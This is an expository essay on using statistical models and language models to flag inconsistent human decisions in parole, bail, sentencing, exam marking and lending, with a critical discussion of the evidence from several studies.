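Each term is the difference between two cases on one fact, and the weights w set how much each fact counts. The software flags a decision if most of the nearest cases had the opposite outcome. Bell, Hong and colleagues (2021) give an invented example from parole in *The Recon Approach*. Suppose the board releases 90% of candidates who have served over 25 years, completed over 15 rehabilitation programmes and had no disciplinary write-ups for five years. The tool flags the other 10%, who have the same combination of facts but stay in prison.

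A reviewer can check such a flag by reading the files of the most similar cases. But someone has to choose how much weight each factor gets when measuring similarity, and there is no neutral way to decide how many years of age equal one previous conviction. Unusual cases are also hard to handle, because even the closest matches may differ from them a lot.

The other method measures the gap between a predictor's estimate and the actual decision, and the auditor flags every gap above a chosen threshold. If the predictor gives a candidate a 90% chance of parole and the board refuses, the gap is 0.9. Even a perfectly calibrated predictor produces flags. If 1,000 candidates each have a 90% chance, the board will refuse about 100 of them, and the prediction can't show which of those refusals, if any, were mistakes.

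With either method, a flag's meaning depends on whose past decisions are used for comparison. Software that compares a judge's decisions with the judge's own record flags departures from that judge's habits, but never consistent harshness. If it uses colleagues' decisions instead, it flags many decisions by a consistently harsh judge.

Which decisions get flagged also depends on the choice of model. Bell and colleagues show two decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions) for the same sample of California parole hearings. The top question in one is whether a psychologist rated the candidate low risk, and in the other it is whether the candidate had a disciplinary write-up in the past five years. The trees predict decisions about equally well, but a refusal that is routine under one could be an anomaly under the other.

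### Bail hearings in Harris County

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) get round this problem by using every good decision tree at once. They used these trees, rather than language models, to audit bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston.

Under a 2019 court settlement, the county releases most people arrested for misdemeanours (lesser crimes) without a bail hearing. People in six categories still go before a magistrate, including those arrested for domestic violence, repeat drink-driving or a new offence while on pretrial release. After hearing from a prosecutor and a public defender, the magistrate either grants a personal bond, which requires no money up front, or sets a secured bond, which does. To set a secured bond, the magistrate must have clear and convincing evidence that the person may flee or endanger the public,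 and must give reasons.

The researchers started with 531,921 cases from 2020 to early 2025. They kept those in the six categories and dropped repeat hearings, releases a magistrate had approved on paper without a hearing, and records with missing values, among other cases. That left 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates, who granted a personal bond in 17.5% of them. The data covered the charge and the defendant's age, sex, race and criminal history, including earlier warrants and pending cases.

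For each magistrate, a program listed every small decision tree that scored within 1% of the best possible one. Statisticians call such a collection a Rashomon set. The sets ranged from 7 to 1,188 trees. The researchers called a decision "unexplainable" if every tree in that magistrate's set predicted it wrongly.

This test is stricter than checking for disagreement with a single model, because it discards flags that come only from the choice of tree. Even so, the share of unexplained decisions ranged from 2% to 33% across magistrates and was about 18% overall, or some 4,000 decisions. These shares depend partly on how the researchers set up the test. They limited the trees to five questions in a row, and deeper trees would have explained more decisions, if only by memorising them. But they also tested the trees on the same cases used to build them, and new cases would probably have left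 more decisions unexplained.

### What was missing from the data

The researchers then read the paperwork, including the magistrates' notes on their reasons, for 100 of the unexplained decisions. Each involved a data error, information from outside the county, or case details missing from the data.

In one case, the data showed a personal bond although the magistrate had argued against it in the comments. Someone had ticked several boxes for the type of bond, which must be a mistake because a hearing can produce only one. In another, the magistrate granted a personal bond to a man who had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, but the county's data did not record that he had been in custody. The missing details often concerned how serious the offence was. Two men faced the same class of family assault charge, and their cases looked alike in the data. The one who had slammed a car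 door on a woman's ankle got a personal bond, and the one who had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their baby did not.

Manchanda and colleagues attribute all 100 unexplained decisions in their sample to "noise", meaning faults in the data rather than disagreement between decision-makers. This is a strong reason not to treat a flag as evidence of arbitrariness. If the sample was random and even 3% of the unexplained decisions were not caused by data faults, the researchers would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one.

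But the check doesn't clear the magistrates either, because it has no comparison group. A reader who looks for a detail that a table of charges and past arrests leaves out will find one in nearly every bail file. To show that the missing details caused the surprising decisions, the researchers would need to find such details less often in decisions that the trees predicted correctly.

The reasons also come from the person who made the decision. Bell and colleagues describe a parole commissioner who refused parole and said the candidate disputed part of the offence. At a later hearing, another commissioner granted parole and said the candidate did not dispute it, although the candidate's account had not changed. A magistrate's note that an assault was severe could likewise be the reason for a decision or a justification for one already made. It would help distinguish the two if other magistrates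 decided from the same facts without seeing the original outcome.

Missing information makes a flag less reliable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 5% of decisions are arbitrary and the software flags half of them. It also flags 15% of the sound decisions, because the data lack something the magistrate knew. Out of 1,000 decisions, it flags 25 arbitrary ones and about 143 sound ones. A flagged decision therefore has about a 15% chance of being arbitrary, compared with 5% for decisions overall. That may justify rereading the file, but it is far too little to accuse anyone.

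Language models could improve these odds. The researchers found the missing details by reading notes, and a language model can read the notes for every case. If the extra details cut false flags from 15% of sound decisions to 3%, nearly half of all flagged decisions would be arbitrary. However, the notes may reveal the outcome (label leakage) or present the magistrate's own view of the case as fact.

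### Predictable magistrates who disagree

After setting the unexplained decisions aside, Manchanda and colleagues fitted one small tree to each magistrate's remaining cases. The trees matched between 75% and 100% of those decisions, and at least 85% for 17 of the 21 magistrates. These figures make the magistrates look more rule-bound than they are, because the researchers had already removed the decisions that no good tree could predict. For a magistrate with 18% of decisions unexplained, a tree that correctly predicts 85% of the rest predicts about 70% of all the magistrate's decisions.

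The trees differed a great deal between the 21 magistrates. Age mattered for all of them, but the other important facts varied. The trees for Magistrate 16 mispredicted 6% of that magistrate's own decisions and a much larger share of those made by Magistrates 1 and 8. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for Magistrates 4 and 9 gave opposite predictions 94% of the time. That figure compares two sets of predictions because no defendant had the same hearing before both magistrates.

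To compare real decisions, the researchers took a case, found a similar one before the same magistrate and another before a different magistrate, and checked whether the outcomes were the same. They did this about 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates. Similar cases had the same outcome 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did.

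The researchers' description of 55% as close to random guessing is true only if the two outcomes are equally common. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the cases, and two people who each refused that share at random would agree 71% of the time. Average agreement can fall below 71% if refusal rates vary widely between magistrates and every pair counts equally, however few cases they heard. The gap between 76% and 55% is more informative than how far either figure is from 50%, because both figures start from the same cases.

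Even that gap probably overstates the disagreement. The researchers had removed the decisions that broke each magistrate's own pattern, which makes individual magistrates look more consistent. The magistrates also heard somewhat different cases. A model that guessed the magistrate from the facts of a case was right 12.7% of the time (averaged over the magistrates), compared with 4.8% by chance. Immigration holds, for example, were more common in some magistrates' cases than in others'. The study has no equivalent of Hong's reshuffling of California parole hearings within a prison and year, so it can't separate the effects of magistrate and caseload as well as Hong's analysis can.

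Flags based on each magistrate's own record would miss all of this disagreement. A magistrate who demands money from nearly every young defendant is highly predictable, so the trees explain those decisions. The flags could also miss prejudice, because if a magistrate treated Black defendants more harshly, a tree could learn that pattern and count the resulting decisions as explained. Whether the defendant was Black was among the 15 most important facts for predicting the decisions of 12 of the 21 magistrates. This is weak evidence of discrimination, because race can stand in for facts missing from the data and the researchers deliberately overfitted the models behind the ranking.

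### The Recon Approach

The Recon Approach is designed to avoid this trap. Kristen Bell, a law professor, developed it with Jenny Hong, Nick McKeown and Catalin Voss of Stanford during early work on the California parole project that became Hong's dissertation. The name refers to its two parts, reconnaissance and reconsideration. Reconnaissance extracts facts from all the records and identifies which of them influence decisions across the system. Reconsideration flags individual decisions that look out of line and passes them to a person for review.

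People often asked Bell and colleagues to drop the reconnaissance and build only the flagging tool, but the team argues that such a tool would entrench any bias already in the system. Suppose that, among candidates with equally good records, the parole board releases 70% of white candidates and 40% of Black candidates. A tool that flags a refusal when the predicted chance of parole was above 50% would flag every refused white candidate in this group and no refused Black candidate. Leaving race out of the data may not help, because other facts in the file can be proxies for it.

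Feedback makes the problem worse. If reviewers reverse some of the flagged refusals and the tool learns from those reversals, it gets better at finding white candidates whom the board should have released. Few Black candidates' cases reach a reviewer, so the tool gets no feedback on the ones it misses, and its success rate could look excellent throughout.

System-wide analysis would reveal the difference in release rates, and the auditor could then change how the tool flags cases. Bell and colleagues suggest predicting the decision for each Black candidate again as if the candidate were not Black, and flagging the case if the prediction changes. Another option is to look for anomalies within each racial group and review each group's cases in proportion to its share of the prison population.

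The flags could go to the parole board's own review unit, the governor's office or lawyers who bring appeals. They would fill a gap in California, where the governor's staff review every decision to grant parole but only a small fraction of refusals. A court there can overturn a refusal only if the record contains practically no evidence that the candidate is dangerous. A refusal takes 120 days to become final, which leaves time for a second look.

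Bell and colleagues set three conditions for using the approach: the decision must call for human judgement, the records must contain nearly everything that might have mattered, and there must be time to reconsider. They name bail hearings as a clear opportunity, but the Harris County results suggest that a court's structured data can be far less complete than the second condition requires. Accurate extraction also matters, and Hong later judged extraction probably too unreliable for picking out individual parole decisions.

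A language model can also flag problems in how a hearing was conducted. The team built an early tool to find language that seems strange in context, and it found a parole commissioner calling a candidate a "smart ass". A commissioner would be unlikely to report that on a form. The tool also flags harmless oddities, so someone who knows parole hearings has to review the results.

### Checking the flags against chance

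A flagging tool can only find anomalies in the facts it tracks. If it learns from reversals, it will also come to focus on facts that affect many cases and overlook those that matter greatly in a few. Bell and colleagues propose three safeguards.

The designers should periodically ask decision-makers, the people they decide about, lawyers, legislators and others which facts to include. They should also publish the list, along with any facts they rejected and why, so that outsiders can see what the tool may miss.

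The third safeguard is to periodically compare flagged cases with randomly chosen ones. Suppose reviewers read 200 flagged refusals and 200 random ones, and reverse 24 of the flagged decisions and 8 of the random ones. The flagged decisions are then three times as likely to be reversed, at 12% compared with 4%. If the two rates were equal, reviewers would do just as well picking cases at random. The random cases also help reviewers estimate how many bad decisions the tool misses, which they can't do from flagged cases alone.

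Bell and colleagues say the tool needs adjusting if the random cases produce more reversals than the flagged ones. That is a weak test, since a tool that only matched random selection would pass. Reviewers also shouldn't know which cases the tool flagged, or they may look harder for faults in those. A reversal shows only that the reviewer disagreed with the decision. If reviewers share the board's prejudices, they will leave the same kinds of bad decisions in place in both groups.

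Auditors also need to be independent of the institution they audit. A parole board official asked the team to remove a researcher who had published evidence of racial disparity in parole, and it was suggested that the board's chief lawyer join instead. The team refused. A board that controls access to the records can pressure auditors long before they flag any decisions.

### Why not let the software decide?

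A model that predicts what a board would normally decide could also be used to make the decision. Bell and colleagues expect critics to ask why anyone should invest in improving human discretion when technology could replace it, and they give three replies.

They argue first that a person facing punishment deserves a hearing from another human being who can understand their situation, even if a statistical model would reach the same result. They also argue that criminal law serves several aims, including public safety, proportionate punishment and room for people to change, while software built to predict crime would serve only the aim that is easiest to measure. Finally, they reject the assumption that algorithms will keep improving but human judgement won't, since audits could help people improve too.

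The argument from dignity is the hardest to answer with better technology because it would hold even if software were more accurate and consistent. The argument about competing aims is stronger against a crime predictor than against a model of the board's past decisions, which already reflect how the board balanced those aims. The last argument is a forecast, and Bell and colleagues accept that it is an open question how much their tools could improve human decisions.

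Whether the software stays advisory depends on rules about who receives its output, when they see it and whether they are free to ignore it, because nothing in the software itself limits it to that role.

### Redo.io: flags for defence lawyers

Komarla (2026), in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?*, describes Redo.io, a Californian non-profit platform she founded. It holds about 95,000 prison records, which she obtained through public records requests. Redo.io gives its results to lawyers who may challenge a sentence years after a judge imposed it.

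One part of the project looks for people who may be serving excessive sentences, using fixed rules about the nature and severity of their offences to pick candidates for resentencing. According to the notes in *prison pop*, a public repository of the project's data and analysis, meeting these criteria doesn't make it certain that a person's sentence was too harsh. The rules in a companion repository, *resentencing data initiative*, don't use race or gender. By Bell and colleagues' argument, the list may still not be even-handed, because criminal records can reflect earlier unequal treatment.

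Another part helps lawyers bring claims under California's Racial Justice Act of 2020, which lets defendants use statistics to show that similar defendants in the same county received lighter treatment. A lawyer can define the group of similar cases with filters or run a nearest-neighbour search on features such as offence severity. Ordinary code then calculates the differences between racial groups. Komarla uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, only to write up the results, because such models often get statistics wrong.

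Examples of similar cases can be as important as the statistics. A state committee found only three cases in which a trial court had ruled on a statistical claim under the Act after a full hearing. In two, the courts rejected the expert's method and faulted the defence for not giving examples of people charged differently for similar conduct. A nearest-neighbour search can help find similar cases, at least when the dispute is over sentences, but charging records are scattered across county agencies and aren't in the prison data.

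Komarla had people with statistical training score 30 of the written reports, which averaged 0.76 out of 1. The reports got full marks for attributing disparities to systemic causes and not to any group's criminality, but the prompt included that instruction, so the score shows only that the model followed it. The reports scored lowest, at about 0.6, on explaining how small samples affect the reliability of a result. Komarla therefore requires a lawyer to review each report before it goes to court.

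The platform lets a lawyer quickly try many definitions of "similar", which makes it more likely that one will show a "significant" difference by luck alone. With 20 unrelated definitions, the chance of this is 64%. Overlapping definitions reduce that chance but don't eliminate it. A lawyer should report how many definitions they tried, and because the tool is public, the other side can test its own.

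The prison data also have gaps similar to those in the Harris County study. The prison system withheld risk scores, education credits and mental health information, among other things, and the records leave out charges that ended without a conviction. A sentence that looks excessive may therefore have an explanation that is missing from the data. In this setting, though, a false flag mostly wastes some of a lawyer's time. The prisoner can gain from the review, and the original judge does not have to justify the unusual sentence to anyone.

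### Chinese courts: alerts to a judge's superiors

Many Chinese courts use similar techniques before a judgment is final, with the official aim of "similar judgments for similar cases". *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (Du, 2019) explains that China's Supreme People's Court wants a judge's decision to be consistent with earlier ones from the same court and the courts above it. The Supreme People's Court told judges to search for similar cases before ruling, and it counted on artificial intelligence to make this practical.

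The official argument for this resembles the one for any inconsistency audit, that people in the same position should get the same result. The leadership also hopes that more consistent rulings across the country will make the courts more credible. *Smart courts, smart justice?*, a Leiden University dissertation on reforms between 2013 and 2022, traces the policy to a belief that automation can turn the administration of justice into a real science and so make it fairer and more efficient.

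Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* draws on fieldwork and court documents to describe how the software searches for similar cases and warns when a draft judgment departs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines. Some platforms also propose a correction. The judge must justify the departure to the court's leadership before going ahead. Court authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as similar. One provincial high court described the change as a move from people watching people to "algorithm-watching-person".

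Luo argues that this creates a presumption against independent reasoning. The Harris County results help show why, because every departure in the researchers' sample had an explanation outside the data. Under the Chinese system, a magistrate would have had to give that explanation to a superior each time or abandon the departure, and abandoning it is less work. Later searches for similar cases will find more uniform judgments, and the next judge who departs from them will look even more unusual.

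Luo's evidence shows more about how the alerts are meant to work and less about how often they change a judgment, and practice varies between courts. *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* (Papagianneas, 2021) compares two platforms described in an official research report. A court in Yibin, Sichuan, built one of them to supervise judges who had resisted oversight in the name of independence. Each court chooses which kinds of cases to flag. The software alerts a higher court, where a person decides whether to step in, and it can freeze a case until the court's president allows it to continue.

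The high court of Jiangxi province built the other platform to reduce judges' workload. It organises files, drafts routine documents and suggests similar cases. It also records every step of a case, and managers can use those records to supervise judges. Papagianneas concludes that both platforms increased control over judges and narrowed their discretion, even though their designers had nearly opposite aims.

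Senior judges in China already guided their juniors' decisions informally. The Yibin platform has one advantage over that practice, because it records each intervention. Those records would help an outside auditor if the court allowed access to them.

### An expected sentence on the prosecutor's screen

Shanghai's "206" system shows prosecutors the expected outcome before they recommend a sentence. Its deep learning models, trained on past verdicts, find similar cases and suggest a sentence using more than 50 facts, such as the suspect's employment and whether the victim has forgiven them. The system also assists judges. Wu and Lin studied it in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, using data from the city's prosecution service.

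Cases took 23% less time when prosecutors used the system. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with its help, compared with 65.6% of those made without it. Wu and Lin treat this as a sign of real improvement, including greater consistency.

The higher acceptance rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Prosecutors may have used the system more in routine cases, where judges accept most recommendations anyway. A judge who consults the same system may also agree with the prosecutor because both have seen the same number. Since the models learned from past verdicts, a suggestion can match what judges usually do without being right.

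Wu and Lin also report several concerns from their fieldwork. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Prosecutors found it very hard to depart from the suggested sentence even when the facts might have justified it. Officials can also avoid responsibility more easily by blaming the software or its developer. Perhaps most troubling, in Wu and Lin's view, is the effect on the defence. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that the prosecution is using it. Prosecutors may nonetheless show its predictions to defendants when negotiating a guilty plea.

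Anchoring also undermines any later audit. An auditor can learn from comparing a decision with a prediction only if the decision-maker decided independently. Once prosecutors have seen the expected sentence, their decisions move closer to it, whether or not their judgement has improved.

In their journal article, *Access to technology, access to justice* (2025), Wu and Lin argue that these risks can be reduced by giving the defence access to the same tools and requiring judges to form an initial opinion before they consult the system. If judges also had to write that opinion down, an auditor could compare it with the final decision and measure how much the software had influenced them.

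## Grading: using a model as a second marker

Exam boards can easily have a second person decide the same case without knowing the first decision, which courts almost never do. A marked script is also a nearly complete case record, because markers are supposed to judge only what the student wrote. The bail data from Harris County, by contrast, often left out whatever had persuaded the magistrate. Markers usually work from a rubric that lists what earns marks, so the auditor doesn't have to decide which facts ought to count. In mathematics or programming, an expert can often check whether an alleged mistake is real, which provides part of the ground truth.

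### How much human markers agree

Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, measured agreement between graders in an undergraduate computer science course that requires proofs. A graduate and an undergraduate teaching assistant each independently graded 30 students' answers to a hard five-part question, choosing one rubric level for the quality of the solution and another for the quality of the writing. They chose the same level 87% of the time for solutions and 95% for writing. Agreement on solutions ranged from 70% to 100% across the parts.

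As in the asylum and bail studies, some of this agreement could be due to chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two markers each pass 80% of scripts, they would be expected to agree on 68% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 87%, kappa is 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For marks on a longer scale, researchers often use weighted kappa, which treats a gap of three points as worse than a gap of one.

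Other studies report correlations. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a version of the intraclass correlation that measures whether two sets of marks put students in similar relative positions. They call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate and 0.75 to 0.9 good. If one marker gives every script five marks fewer than a colleague, this statistic equals 1, even though the two never give the same mark. It therefore detects pattern noise and occasion noise but not level noise, so an auditor who wants to find harsh markers also has to compare averages.

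### Check scores

An exam board can use a machine's score to decide which scripts need a second human marker. The US testing organisation ETS did this for the essays in the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. Its software, e-rater, is older than today's language models. It calculates a score from features such as vocabulary, organisation and the rate of grammatical errors. According to the test-preparation company PowerScore, ETS began using e-rater to check GRE markers in 2008.

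*Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes a procedure that uses e-rater's score only to check the human score. One person and e-rater each score the essay. If the two scores are close, the human score stands. If they are not, a second person scores the essay, and the result is the average of the two human scores. If those two scores differ by more than a point, a third person scores the essay as well.

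The GRE's essay scale runs from 0 to 6. An earlier report by the same team, *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (2012), gives a difference of 0.5 as the threshold for a second reading. A lower threshold catches more errors but requires more marking. As an invented example, suppose that the first markers of 1,000 essays get 900 exactly right and 100 wrong by one point, and that the machine's scores follow a bell curve around the right score with a standard deviation of half a point.

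| Threshold | Wrong marks caught | Wrong marks missed | Right marks reread | Total extra readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84 | 16 | 286 | 370 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 50 | 41 | 91 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 84 | 2 | 18 |

Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 catches 34 more errors and takes about two extra readings per error. Lowering it again to 0.5 catches another 34 but takes about eight extra readings per error. Eight might be worthwhile for a test that decides admissions but wasteful for a weekly quiz.

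Averaging in a correct second score only partly corrects an error in the first. If the first score is a point too high, the average is still half a point too high, and the one-point gap is too small to bring in a third reader. The check also misses any error that the machine and the human marker both make.

Because people determine the final score, a flawed machine mostly wastes markers' time. Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, tested this by deliberately biasing e-rater to simulate training it on a less able group of test takers. The need for extra human scores rose by 5% to 8%, but the final writing scores agreed better with those from all-human scoring. This is probably because the biased machine disagreed with the first marker more often, so more essays got a second human reading.

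According to ETS, e-rater agreed with a human marker more closely than two human markers agreed with each other on one type of GRE essay and one type of essay in TOEFL, its English test. A machine can achieve this simply by having less random error in its scores than a human marker. Suppose two markers' scores correlate at 0.7 and their disagreements are random. A machine that reproduced the average score of a very large panel would correlate with either marker at √0.7, or about 0.84, because only one of the two scores being compared would contain random error. It would also reproduce any bias the panel shared. ETS recommends e-rater for essays scored on the quality of the writing, not on whether their claims are correct, so the agreement is not evidence that it can check those claims.

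Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, later argued for combining human and machine scores instead. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* describes a later practice in which ETS averages the two scores when they closely agree and has a second person score the essay when they don't. Averaging gives the machine direct influence over marks. If e-rater overrates an essay by 0.4 points, averaging raises the mark by 0.2, whereas a check-score threshold of 0.5 would leave it unchanged.

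A scoring model that stays fixed can also help detect changes that affect all the markers together. If everyone gradually becomes more lenient, double marking won't reveal it, because the markers will still agree. *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score* (Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer, 2014) evaluated the essay-scoring program e-rater for this purpose. A widening gap between human and machine scores would still need investigation, since the essays may have changed in ways that e-rater doesn't measure.

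### Missed errors or invented ones?

Most research on grading with language models treats the human mark as correct and measures how closely a model reproduces it. That is a reasonable first test of whether a model can replace a marker. But an audit tests the human mark, so when the model and the marker disagree, someone has to find out which mark is right.

Ting and O'Briain (2025), in *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models*, tried this in a final-year course on statistics and machine learning for astronomers. They analysed four homework assignments from each of ten students, with about eight coding questions per assignment. The human graders were senior undergraduates who had recently taken the course. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the same work, but only the human grades counted. The models had the lecturer's solutions,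 and also each student's earlier answers so that they wouldn't deduct marks twice for one misunderstanding. Ting and O'Briain prompted them to start from full marks and give generous partial credit.

Both models still graded more harshly than the people did. Ting and O'Briain compared the human and model scores using R², the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. R² was 0.83 for Claude and 0.63 for Gemini, equivalent to correlations of about 0.91 and 0.79. These figures use each student's average over four assignments, so they rest on only ten points per model. Averaging also partly cancels out errors on single assignments, which wouldn't happen in an audit that flags individual scripts.

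The researchers then compared the recorded errors question by question and concluded that the harsher grades mostly reflected real errors that human graders had missed. For example, Claude consistently caught mistakes in matrix operations that made students' algorithms wrong and that human graders often overlooked. The human graders also penalised the same omission, such as a missing derivation, differently from one student to the next. Gemini did worse, sometimes taking off many marks for acceptable chart design choices and grading equivalent work inconsistently.

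This is direct evidence that a language model can find mistakes in human grading, but it doesn't show how often. The conclusion rests on examples and on the researchers' judgement of who was right, without a count of valid and invalid deductions. A stronger test would mix human and model deductions, hide the source of each and have independent experts decide which are valid.

Some disagreements don't fit either explanation. Ting and O'Briain reproduce an example in which a model graded a student who had calculated three quantities correctly but hadn't derived the formula. The question asked students to show all their work, so the model took off half the marks. A grader who gave more credit might have noticed the missing derivation but cared less about it.

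### Strictness is partly a setting

Different readings of the rubric caused much of the disagreement in the course that Mahinpei and colleagues studied. Their grading system used OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Two copies graded each answer, and a third chose the better of the two gradings. The system matched the graduate assistants on 67% of solution ratings and the undergraduate assistants on 63%, while the assistants matched each other on 87%. On the last part of the question, the assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time, but the system agreed with each group 33% of the time.

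When two assistants disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error, whereas the system often disagreed with an assistant because it treated a real mistake more severely. The system also penalised students for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different method from the instructor's. An auditor who flagged every disagreement on the last part would have sent two-thirds of the answers to another marker, compared with 7% under double marking by the two assistants.

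Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using models to point out possible problems for a person to review, but not to assign the final rubric level. That fits their results well. A list of possible errors would help catch mistakes that people overlook, and the course staff would still decide how much each one matters.

Sapkota and Murshed (2026) found in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* that a model's strictness depends heavily on its instructions. They tested six configurations of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 28 students' answers to seven discrete mathematics questions. Their first prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification, and the models marked more harshly than people did. They then wrote a more liberal prompt that told the models to give credit for valid ideas even when the notation or presentation was imperfect.

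The liberal prompt brought every configuration closer to the human marks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average gap in the total exam score fell from 12.7 to 8.0 marks. But its correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, so the students' relative positions matched less well. Exact matches were rare under both prompts, and even the best configurations gave the same mark as the human graders on only 22% of answers.

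Adjusting a model to match human marks makes sense if the aim is to imitate the markers, but it limits an audit. The adjusted model may still reveal that one marker is harsher than the rest. It can no longer show that all the markers are too lenient, because the auditor has used their average as the standard.

Sapkota and Murshed use the human marks as the reference but acknowledge that they may be noisy. They recommend that future studies use several independent markers. Without a second human mark for each answer, they can't tell how much of the gap between the model and human marks came from the models and how much from the people.

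They also propose a check for inconsistency that doesn't need a correct mark for each answer. It would divide the answers to one question into small random groups and ask a model to look for similar reasoning that had earned different marks. After several rounds with new groups, an instructor would review the flagged answers, starting with the most serious. They designed the check for a model's marks, but an auditor could apply it to marks given by people.

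### When the second marker is unreliable

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models grade consistently enough to be useful. They used 180 reports that graduate students in software engineering had written about research papers. Each report had been graded by one of five teaching assistants. Two inexpensive models, xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast and OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, each graded all the reports three times, with the same prompt and the randomness setting at zero.

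Grok's repeated rankings agreed moderately well with each other, while GPT's agreed poorly. Agreement between the two models was also poor. These results don't depend on how well the teaching assistants graded, because they compare the models only with themselves and each other. A check-score system built on such a model would send many scripts to a second marker because of the model's own occasion noise.

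To test agreement with people, the researchers counted how many of the 29 reports graded B or lower each model placed in its bottom fifth. A random fifth of the reports would include about six of the 29. The best of the six runs put nine there. Averaging GPT's three runs should reduce random error, but the average put only five there.

The human grades may partly explain this poor result. Zhou and colleagues assume that a low grade is reliable if the student didn't appeal, but a student can accept a grade that another assistant would have raised. Some reports also got low grades for breaking rules such as the word limit. Nobody graded the reports a second time, so the study can't show how well another person would have done on the same test.

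The researchers also had Grok grade the first 50 reports in one continuing conversation, so the earlier reports and grades stayed in its input. The grades differed significantly from those it gave when grading each report separately. Grading the reports in alphabetical order and in reverse alphabetical order produced rankings with an intraclass correlation of only 0.53, so a student's rank depended partly on when their report was graded.

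Zhou and colleagues conclude that the conversation history also moved the grades away from human standards, but the evidence is thin. Grok's bottom fifth contained 42% of the low-graded reports when it graded them separately, and 33% or 25% when it graded them in sequence. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 12 such reports among the 50, so the difference is one or two reports. The shift in grades is still enough reason to start a new session for every script.

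### Checking markers without replacing them

Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, treats using AI to check markers very differently from using it to replace them. Its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, so an exam board can't use AI as the only marker. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, guidance from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, explains that an assessor must be a person who can make judgements.

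In January 2026, Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) described AI as promising for quality assurance and marker training but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Ofqual updated its 2024 policy on AI in July 2026 to put more emphasis on innovation and growth. According to Ofqual's notice, which BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children, republished, the regulatory approach remains the same. (The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction, with an exemption for some tools that only review grading a teacher has already done.)

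Ofqual's reasons go beyond accuracy. Students can challenge a mark and have someone review it, which is harder if nobody can explain how a model produced the mark. Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, argues that students legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their work and that the exam system works because people trust it. A human examiner still makes and explains the final decision when a model is used only as a check.

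Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), the working paper behind Ofqual's January statement, explains why agreement with human marks isn't enough to justify a system. A model might be meant to predict the marks that human markers would give, replicate their marking along with its flaws, complement their judgement or improve on it, and each aim needs different evidence. Williamson also says a model used as the sole marker needs stronger evidence than one used as a quality check, because the evidence should match the stakes and the model's influence on the result.

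A model's design affects which errors it can find. According to Williamson, systems trained on human marks can learn the markers' biases. Such a system predicts the marks that humans would give, so it may miss a prejudice that most markers share. A general-purpose language model that works from a prompt doesn't learn from those marks, though it can pick up biases from its training data.

The e-Assessment Association, which represents people who work in digital assessment, wants exam boards to move faster on AI. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, it points out that human markers also get tired and their standards drift. It cites a project in which AI matched moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses, and sent people the responses it was less confident about. Moderated marks are a better standard than one person's first mark. But people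 can miss the model's confident mistakes if they check only low-confidence answers, and Williamson warns that a model's stated confidence may not reflect its accuracy.

Some English schools use both a model and teachers to mark practice exams, which don't count towards the final qualification. *Double Marker*, a guide from No More Marking, the company that runs the system, describes a pilot in 14 schools in June and July 2026. AI ranks pupils' English papers by comparing them, and teachers mark a sample of answers without seeing the AI's results, which prevents the anchoring that Wu and Lin observed among Shanghai prosecutors. The software flags large differences between a teacher's mark and the AI's, and a senior marker makes the final decision.

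Double Marker still gives AI a much larger role than the GRE's check scores did. Each teacher marks only about six or seven scripts, and the software uses those marks to convert the AI's ranking into marks for everyone. This saves teachers a lot of work, but the AI determines most pupils' marks. The scripts that no teacher has read also have no human mark that could trigger a flag.

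## Hiring and lending: comparing similar applications

An exam board keeps every script, the mark scheme and usually a record of who marked what. Employers and lenders may keep equivalent records, but they rarely show them to outsiders. An auditor needs the files of both rejected and accepted applicants to find similar applicants who got different decisions. The auditor also needs to know who made each decision, to tell a harsh loan officer from one who happened to get weak applicants.

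An auditor also needs to know which criteria were in force at the time of each decision, and these can be hard to establish. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes the rules for corporate loans at Erste Bank, an Austrian bank. The main policy has 90 numbered paragraphs and seven annexes, refers to 38 other documents and changes regularly. An auditor who applied this year's version to last year's files would flag decisions that were right when the bank made them.

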